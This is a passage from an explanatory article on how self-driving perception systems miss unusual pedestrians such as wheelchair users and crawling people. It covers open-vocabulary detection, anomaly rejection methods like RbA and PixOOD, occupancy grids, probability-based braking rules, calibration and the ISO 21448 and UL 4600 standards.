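| Construction worker | 55.9% | 60.2% | 63.9% |
| Stroller | 37.7% | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| Bicycle | 70.0% | 72.8% | 77.3% |

Yang and colleagues provide a better test of pretraining. They replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images that had a mix of classes similar to that of nuScenes. Average precision fell from 27.6% to 12.2% for the rarest classes but stayed at about 80% for the common ones. The two camera detectors also differ in design, so the amount of training data may not explain the whole drop.

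The pretrained model also helped at long range. On recordings from American highways, with objects up to 230 metres away, average precision for people rose from 58.4% with LiDAR alone to 68.7%.

Describing classes in words creates errors of its own. FOMO-3D scored 50.0% on "pushable-pullable" objects, while the earlier system scored 58.1%. Few captions would contain the phrase "pushable-pullable", which may explain the low score. Yang and colleagues also warn that OWLv2 may not divide objects into classes the way a driving dataset does, citing trucks and trailers as an example.

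FOMO-3D is too slow to run in real time. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in a second, so a model that takes a second to produce a result cannot control emergency braking. Yang and colleagues suggest using FOMO-3D to label recorded data, or training a smaller, faster network to reproduce its outputs. Ordinary detectors have a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *MicroVision*'s tests, a transformer-based detector was more accurate in complex scenes with partly hidden objects, while YOLO11 balanced the two better for real-time use.

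General-purpose language models that accept images can also draw boxes around objects. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) tested one, Rex-Omni, on LVIS, a collection of everyday images with many rare classes. Without training on that collection, Rex-Omni came second to a larger language model. The paper attributes such models' advantage over Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, to their better understanding of language. Grounding DINO scored 47.7% on a measure that combines the share of objects found with the share of its reports that were correct. LVIS does not test unusual pedestrians, but this score shows that a detector that accepts any name as a prompt can fall far short of finding every object with that name.

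Wheelchairs vary widely in frame, method of propulsion and accessories. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 images to test whether networks trained on other pictures could identify the type of wheelchair. Three ordinary image networks did well on clear images but worse on strongly blurred ones. Learning what unusual wheelchairs look like therefore does not remove the errors caused by blur.

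### The dispute over scale

Some people argue that more data and larger models will keep reducing the errors until they are rare enough to accept. The OWLv2 experiment supports this, as does Gemini's 97.7% score on rotated objects that other models failed on. A fleet can also record every unusual person it passes and add the recordings to the next round of training. Supporters do not have to show that errors will disappear, since human drivers also miss people.

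The opposing position is that there will always be new kinds of unusual object. People invent vehicles, wear costumes and carry furniture, and these combine with every posture and viewpoint. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* states that driving systems constantly encounter new objects, which makes detectors with a fixed list of classes unreliable. On this view, a falling average error rate is not very reassuring, because the remaining errors affect the same few people.

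Both positions can be right about the trend. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the chance that the next person belongs to a kind missing from the data:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds recorded exactly once / people recorded

Suppose a developer has recorded a million people, including 200 kinds that appear only once. The chance that the next person belongs to a kind missing from the data is then 0.02%, so a fleet that passes 10 million people a day would meet about 2,000 from missing kinds. With 100 times as much data, 2,000 kinds might appear only once. The chance would fall to 0.002%, or 200 people a day, even though the list of kinds was still growing. If 8,000 kinds appeared only once instead, the fleet would still meet 800 people a day from missing kinds. If the number of kinds seen once kept growing at that faster rate, cutting the original 2,000 people a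 day to 200 would take about 100,000 times as much data.

A detector may still recognise a person of a new kind by generalising from other people. If it misses half of the 200, it misses 100 people a day, but if it misses 2%, it misses four. The dispute is therefore about how quickly the chance of meeting a new kind falls and how often a detector misses kinds it has never trained on.

Yang and colleagues found that large-scale pretraining helps with rare kinds. Their system trained on labelled examples of every class in the test, so their results do not show whether pretraining also helps with kinds missing from the training data. To find out, researchers could train the same detector on increasingly large datasets that all exclude certain kinds of people, such as those crawling or riding hand-powered cycles. They would then test it, at a fixed false-positive rate, on those people and on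 ordinary pedestrians of the same size in the same places and light.

If the miss rate for the excluded kinds fell towards the rate for ordinary pedestrians as the data grew, that would support the view that more data removes the errors. If it levelled off well above that rate, developers would have to keep finding and adding new kinds. The test is harder with models trained on billions of web images, because nobody can easily check what those images contain. Testers would have to build new vehicles and costumes after the training data was collected.

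Adding look-alikes such as mannequins to the training data should reduce errors as long as their images differ in some way from images of people. If the images are identical, more data can only improve the classifier's estimate of how likely each one is, and telling the two apart takes another sensor or a closer view.

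## Acting safely when an object has not been recognised

However much data developers collect, a vehicle's classifier will still mislabel some people. The vehicle can avoid hitting many of them if it detects that an object is unfamiliar, or detects something solid in the road without identifying it. It can also brake even when there is only a small chance that the object is a person.

### Scores that mark an object as unfamiliar

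Most classifiers turn their raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

These probabilities always add up to one, so they only show how the classes compare. Suppose a classifier gives a walking adult a score of 10 for "pedestrian" and 5 for "street object", and gives a sofa 1 and −4. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the classifier assigns both a 99.3% probability of "pedestrian", even though the sofa's scores are much lower.

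A simple rejection rule marks an object as unfamiliar if its highest class probability is below a limit. It would accept the sofa. Requiring a minimum raw score would reject the sofa, but as an earlier example showed, a linear classifier can also give a high raw score to an image far from every class. Measuring distance to known examples avoids this problem. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an object is from a class mean relative to how much the class varies in that direction.

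A distance score can only be as good as the features used to compute it. Nayal and colleagues list results for older methods on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 photographs of unexpected objects. The Mahalanobis distance had an average precision of 22.9%, compared with 20.6% for the highest-probability rule.

De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe a newer distance method, PixOOD, which uses features from a large pretrained network. It works as follows:

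1. The network divides the image into small patches and describes each with a set of features.
2. During training, the program summarises the patches of each known class with 1,000 prototypes.
3. For a new patch, it measures the distance to the nearest prototype of each class, and a small network scores how well the patch fits that class.
4. It compares these two numbers with those of the class's training patches. The result is a value between 0 and 1, which is high if the patch resembles the class.
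5. It subtracts the highest of these values from 1 to get the patch's anomaly score.

The program scores each class separately, so the scores do not have to add up to one and can all be low. A patch counts as unfamiliar only if it fits no known class.

### Regions that every known class rejects

RbA, short for "rejected by all", applies the same idea to regions of an image. Nayal and colleagues built it on Mask2Former, a network that labels every pixel, and trained it on 2,975 street images with 19 known classes. The network contains 100 object queries, each of which learns to look for a region of a certain kind. To score a pixel, RbA takes these steps:

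1. Each query proposes a region by giving every pixel a membership value between 0 and 1.
2. Each query also estimates the probability that its region belongs to each class. It can answer "no object", so its probabilities for the known classes may all be low.
3. For each class, the program multiplies every query's membership value for the pixel by its class probability, and adds the products. The total is the class's vote.
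4. It passes each vote through the tanh function, which keeps it below 1, and adds up the results. The outlier score is the negative of this sum:

RbA = −Σ tanh(vote for class k)

The method depends on the queries working independently. Nayal and colleagues tested this by switching off every query except the one that specialised in a given class. Accuracy hardly changed for most classes, though it fell for rare ones such as trains and buses. Each specialised query therefore behaves much like a separate yes-or-no detector, and all of them can return "no" for an unknown object.

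Adding the votes also prevents false alarms at the edges of known objects, where two classes each receive a moderate vote. The table uses invented votes to show the difference.

| Pixel | Votes | Highest vote | Sum after tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a car | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Edge between car and road | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Unknown object | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A rule that used only the highest vote would rate the edge as more likely to be unknown than the inside of the car. Summing the votes marks both as familiar and still flags the unknown object.

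Nayal and colleagues also trained a second version to reject unknown objects. They pasted objects from 300 everyday photographs into street scenes and adjusted 0.21% of the network's weights to raise the outlier score on those objects. Accuracy on the known classes barely changed. The table gives average precision, here calculated over pixels instead of whole objects.

| Benchmark | RbA | RbA trained with pasted objects |
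|---|---|---|
| Road Anomaly | 78.5% | 85.4% |
| SMIYC, anomalies anywhere in the scene | 86.1% | 90.9% |
| SMIYC, obstacles on the road | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 61.0% | 70.8% |

Most of RbA's lead over the older methods comes from the network it uses. On Road Anomaly, the same network scored 77.3% using only the highest vote, and adding the votes together raised that by just over one percentage point. With an older network, ResNet-101, the untrained version of RbA scored only 38.1%. Adding the votes did reduce false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, RbA also flagged 11.8% of the normal ones, compared with 16.9% for the highest-vote rule.

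### Newer results and harder tests

Scores on SMIYC have since risen close to the maximum. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) estimate how common each patch's features are within every known class, then average the scores over whole objects. Their system scored 95.5% on road obstacles, the highest in their comparison, and 95.9% on anomalies anywhere, just below the 96.3% of UNO, an earlier method. They list RbA at 95.1% and 94.5% on the same tests, well above its original scores. *Supplementary Material for "RbA"* (2023) includes results with extra training data, which may explain the increase. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 93.1%.

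Some newer methods also use language. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, argue that most existing methods measure familiarity by visual resemblance alone, so they can flag an odd cloud or an unusually coloured tree as an anomaly. Their system also compares image features with the names of the known classes. It scored 95.1% on SMIYC's anomalies but 91.0% on its road obstacles, where a method that does not use language scored 93.3%.

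High scores on SMIYC do not guarantee good results elsewhere. Delić and colleagues also report results on ISSU, a larger benchmark, for methods trained on the same street images as before. On road obstacles in its "temporal" part, RbA's average precision was 37.9%, and catching 95% of the unknown pixels meant flagging 87.9% of the normal ones. SAFe's average precision was 85.8%, and it flagged 4.8% of normal pixels at the same detection rate. But for anomalies anywhere in the scene, SAFe's average precision was only 28.7%.

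Results can depend even more on which part of the image a benchmark scores. De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD on 1,203 images of small obstacles on roads. Average precision was 87.5% when they scored only the road region, as the benchmark normally does, and 0.2% when they scored the whole image. The obstacles cover so few pixels that false alarms on buildings and trees far outnumber them. A vehicle can ignore alarms away from the road only if it has correctly located the road.

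Speed is a further obstacle. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres. De Martino and colleagues made PixOOD fast enough for a vehicle, at up to 75 images a second on an embedded computer, but they used images 640 pixels wide. The 87.5% score came from images 2,048 pixels wide.

### Which errors rejection catches

None of these benchmarks shows how well rejection protects unusual pedestrians. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains that the anomalies in RoadAnomaly21, the dataset used for SMIYC's anomaly scores, fall outside the 19 known classes. A crawling person belongs to a known class, so a method that flagged one would be penalised for a false alarm, even though flagging the person might save their life.

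For the two-feature example, the table gives each object's total similarity to all the stored objects at a sensitivity of 3. It marks an object as unfamiliar if the total is below 0.01.

| Object | Total similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking adult | 97 | Familiar |
| Mannequin | 97 | Familiar |
| Wheelchair user | 3.2 | Familiar |
| Deer | 0.0020 | Unfamiliar |
| Person crawling | 0.0005 | Unfamiliar |

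Rejecting unfamiliar objects catches the crawling person but misses the mannequin, which looks as familiar to the classifier as a real adult. RbA's errors on distant animals and a toy car, described earlier, have the same cause.

The classifier can also fail to reject unusual members of a class. If the training data contained no wheelchair users, the one in the table would still have a similarity of 0.25 to the bins and bollards. That is 25 times the limit, so the classifier would treat her as a familiar street object and not reject her. Rejection protects an unusual pedestrian only if they look unlike every known class.

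Networks also fail on scenes that look ordinary. In his Karlsruhe doctoral dissertation, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) looked for failures by comparing two models that had learned the same task in different ways. Where they disagreed, at least one was wrong. These failures occurred most often in seemingly normal situations, where an alarm for unfamiliar objects would probably not have gone off.

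Even a correct alarm helps only if the vehicle responds to it, and Uber's software in Tempe ignored unknown objects outside the car's path.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A vehicle can avoid an object without recognising it. LiDAR software can estimate the road surface, discard the laser points that lie on it, and group the remaining points into solid objects. Each group has a position and a size, and the software can estimate its speed and direction by tracking it from one scan to the next.

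Stereo cameras measure distance from the difference between two views. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that shifts by s pixels between the views is at a distance of

distance = f × B / s

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. An error of a quarter of a pixel changes the distance estimate by less than a metre. At 100 metres, the shift is only 3 pixels, and the same error could give an estimate anywhere from 92 to 109 metres. Stereo is therefore much less useful for deciding early whether a distant object is on the road.

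An occupancy grid combines such measurements over time. It divides the space around the vehicle into cells and stores the probability that each one is full. When a laser beam returns from a cell, the program raises that cell's probability and lowers the probability of each cell the beam crossed to reach it. Suppose a cell starts at 50%, and a return is four times as likely if the cell is full as if it is empty. One return raises the probability to 80%, and a second independent one raises it to 94%. Some developers train networks to produce a similar map from camera images. Tesla presented one in 2022.

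These methods help with both kinds of error. A wheelchair user occupies space just as a walking adult does, so the map shows both. A figure on a bus poster is flat, so the map shows only the side of the bus. A mannequin standing in the road does appear on the map, but the car should avoid hitting it anyway.

These methods can also miss real obstacles and report false ones. Someone lying on the road may be only 30 centimetres high. A LiDAR whose beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically would record about four rows of points from that person at 20 metres, but only one or two at 60 metres, and the software might mistake so few for a bump in the road. Exhaust fumes, spray and a drifting plastic bag can look like solid obstacles.

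A map of occupied space also doesn't show how an object is likely to behave or how vulnerable it is, both of which a class label can indicate. An object 1.2 metres high on the kerb could be a bin, which will stay there, or a wheelchair user about to cross. Once the object moves, the vehicle can extrapolate the object's path, which would have been enough to predict the Tempe collision. Before then, the object's past motion gives no warning. If the car can't avoid both a cardboard box and a stroller, it has to distinguish between them because the stroller might contain a child.

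### Predicting vulnerability instead of class

Researchers in Jena, Germany, tried to predict vulnerability directly. Rühle, Rodner and Denzler (2015), in *Beyond Thinking in Common Categories*, argue that nobody can build a separate classifier for everything that might appear in front of a car. They sorted obstacles into four levels by how badly a collision with the car would harm them:

| Level | Obstacles |
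|---|---|
| Fatal | Pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, baby strollers |
| Heavy | Oncoming vehicles |
| Medium | Parked vehicles and vehicles ahead |
| Small | Walls, trees, poles and other background objects |

With this scheme, confusing a wheelchair user with a pedestrian does no harm, because both belong to the same level. The scheme also helps a driver or vehicle choose where to steer. In the researchers' example, a car too close to a wheelchair user to stop can swerve into boxes instead of oncoming traffic.

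The data came from a stereo camera behind a car's windscreen, whose built-in software had already marked the obstacles. People labelled about 10,000 of them in 17 street recordings. The program described small patches of each obstacle in the greyscale image and the map of stereo shifts. It matched each patch to the most similar of 25,000 sample patches from the training data, counted how often each sample was matched, and used the counts to choose a level. The counts ignore where each patch was, so the program does not need an obstacle to have a particular outline.

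Rühle and colleagues tested the program on each recording after training it on the other 16. Average recognition is the mean of the accuracies for the four levels, so each level counts equally, however common it is.

| Method | Accuracy | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 43.9% | 25.0% |
| Greyscale image only | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| Stereo shifts only | 79.5% | 65.6% |
| Image and stereo shifts | 83.6% | 69.1% |
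| Human expert, shown only the cropped obstacle | 91.7% | 83.6% |

Shape and depth contributed at least as much as appearance. The expert's errors also show that some crops contained too little information for anyone to judge reliably.

The researchers then compared the program with a commercial pedestrian detector on the narrower task of separating the "fatal" level from everything else. The program had an accuracy of 95.0% and an average recognition of 66.8%, while the detector had 93.2% and 65.3%. The high accuracy is less reassuring than it looks because most of the obstacles were not people, so a program could achieve it by rarely answering "fatal". Given both figures, the program must have recognised only roughly 34% to 39% of the most vulnerable obstacles, and the detector about 31% to 37%.

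Rühle and colleagues conclude that a detector with a fixed pedestrian template is not enough, but their results show only a small advantage for the alternative. They do not report results for wheelchair users or strollers separately. The most accurate version took almost a second per image, although a faster program could shorten that. Above all, the method still learns vulnerability from the look of the training obstacles. It would probably rate a mannequin as "fatal", and it could rate an unfamiliar kind of wheelchair as background.

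### Braking on a small probability

A classifier's top label is a poor basis for braking, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that an object in the car's path is a person, C_false the cost of braking needlessly, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a person. On average, braking costs (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on costs p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

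p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the limit is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. The exemplar rule gave the wheelchair user a probability of 0.18, which is well above that limit. Counting a needless stop as 1, the expected loss is 0.82 from braking and 17.8 from carrying on. The car therefore stops for her, even though the classifier's top label is "street object".

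The rule needs no new training data and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It does not help with look-alikes, because the mannequin's probability of 0.9999 is above any sensible limit. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the car brake for weaker look-alikes as well.

A car can also slow down gently, which costs less than an emergency stop if the object turns out to be harmless. Suppose that slowing needlessly costs 0.05, and that slowing for a real person halves the expected harm. With the other costs unchanged, the cheapest choices are then:

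- carry on if the probability is below 0.1%
- slow down if it is between 0.1% and 1.9%
- brake hard if it is above 1.9%

The probability that the object will enter the car's path matters too. If there is a 30% chance that the wheelchair user will move into the lane, the probability of a person in the path is 0.18 × 0.3, or 0.054, which is still above the limit. For a bin far back on the pavement, the probability would be below the limit. The class matters less for anything solid already in the lane, since hitting a sofa at speed can injure the car's passengers.

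### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 18% of the objects given a 0.18 probability of being a person are people. Nayal and colleagues point out that classifiers' probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Suppose a network gives each object in a group a 0.5% probability of being a person, but 4% of them are people. The car carries on, with an expected loss of 3.96 per object, when braking would have reduced it to 0.96.

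One common correction divides all the raw scores by a constant chosen on held-back data. Dividing by 2 would turn a probability of 0.5% into 6.6%, which is above the limit. But the correction treats every object with the same scores alike. If a bollard and a wheelchair user both had a probability of 0.5%, both would rise to 6.6%, and the car would brake for the bollard too.

Like a low overall miss rate, good average calibration can hide errors about a small group. Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 objects a 0.5% probability of being a person, and 50 of them are people, as predicted. If ten of those 50 are the only wheelchair users, the network has underestimated the probability for all ten, and a calibration test on all 10,000 objects would not reveal it. Developers have to check calibration separately for wheelchair users.

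The rule can also make a car brake too often if it frequently passes harmless objects. Suppose a car passes 500 bollards a day close to its path and gives each a 2% probability of being a person. The rule makes it brake 500 times. If 2% of these objects really were people, the stops would be worthwhile, with a loss of 490 compared with an expected loss of 990 for carrying on. If only one in 100,000 is a person, the 2% estimate is far too high, and the same rule causes a loss of about 500 a day to prevent an expected loss of 0.5.

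A needless stop is more dangerous with a car close behind than on an empty road. If a developer sets C_false, the penalty for a needless stop, to 1 in every situation, the car will brake too readily in dense traffic.

Repeated decisions add false alarms. At 20 images a second, a classifier assesses a bollard 100 times if it is in view for five seconds. If each image had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, the car would brake for 63% of bollards. Requiring five high readings in a row would remove almost all of these stops, but would delay braking by about 0.2 seconds, or 3 metres at 50 km/h. It would not remove errors that persist from image to image, such as those caused by a convincing mannequin.

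People use earlier images in much the same way. Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022), in *A-Eye*, had people drive a simulated car while seeing only the road as labelled by a deliberately undertrained network. At first the drivers braked suddenly when a few pixels changed to "pedestrian" or "vehicle". With practice they ignored such patches, because the preceding images had shown nothing there. This is risky because a child who steps out from behind a parked car also appears where the preceding images showed nothing.

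### What safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a classifier may miss a wheelchair user even though no part of it has broken. The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones, using methods such as simulation and road tests.

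Once a developer has heard of a case like DREDF's, a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair is a known situation that the developer can test. A person in a costume that nobody has thought of is still an unknown situation, and the developer can only estimate how often such situations will occur. ISO 21448 does not set a maximum miss rate for either kind, so developers must choose and justify their own criterion for acceptable risk.

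UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists many topics the argument should address, including vulnerable road users and the limits of the perception system. It also calls for developers to keep checking their assumptions once the vehicle is in use. Like ISO 21448, it does not prescribe a particular detector or a pass mark.

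A developer could therefore follow both standards without publishing how often its vehicles miss wheelchair users. Accounts of single crashes, such as Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, do not show how often such misses happen. Outsiders would learn more if developers published miss rates for separate groups of road users and the number of needless stops at the same settings.
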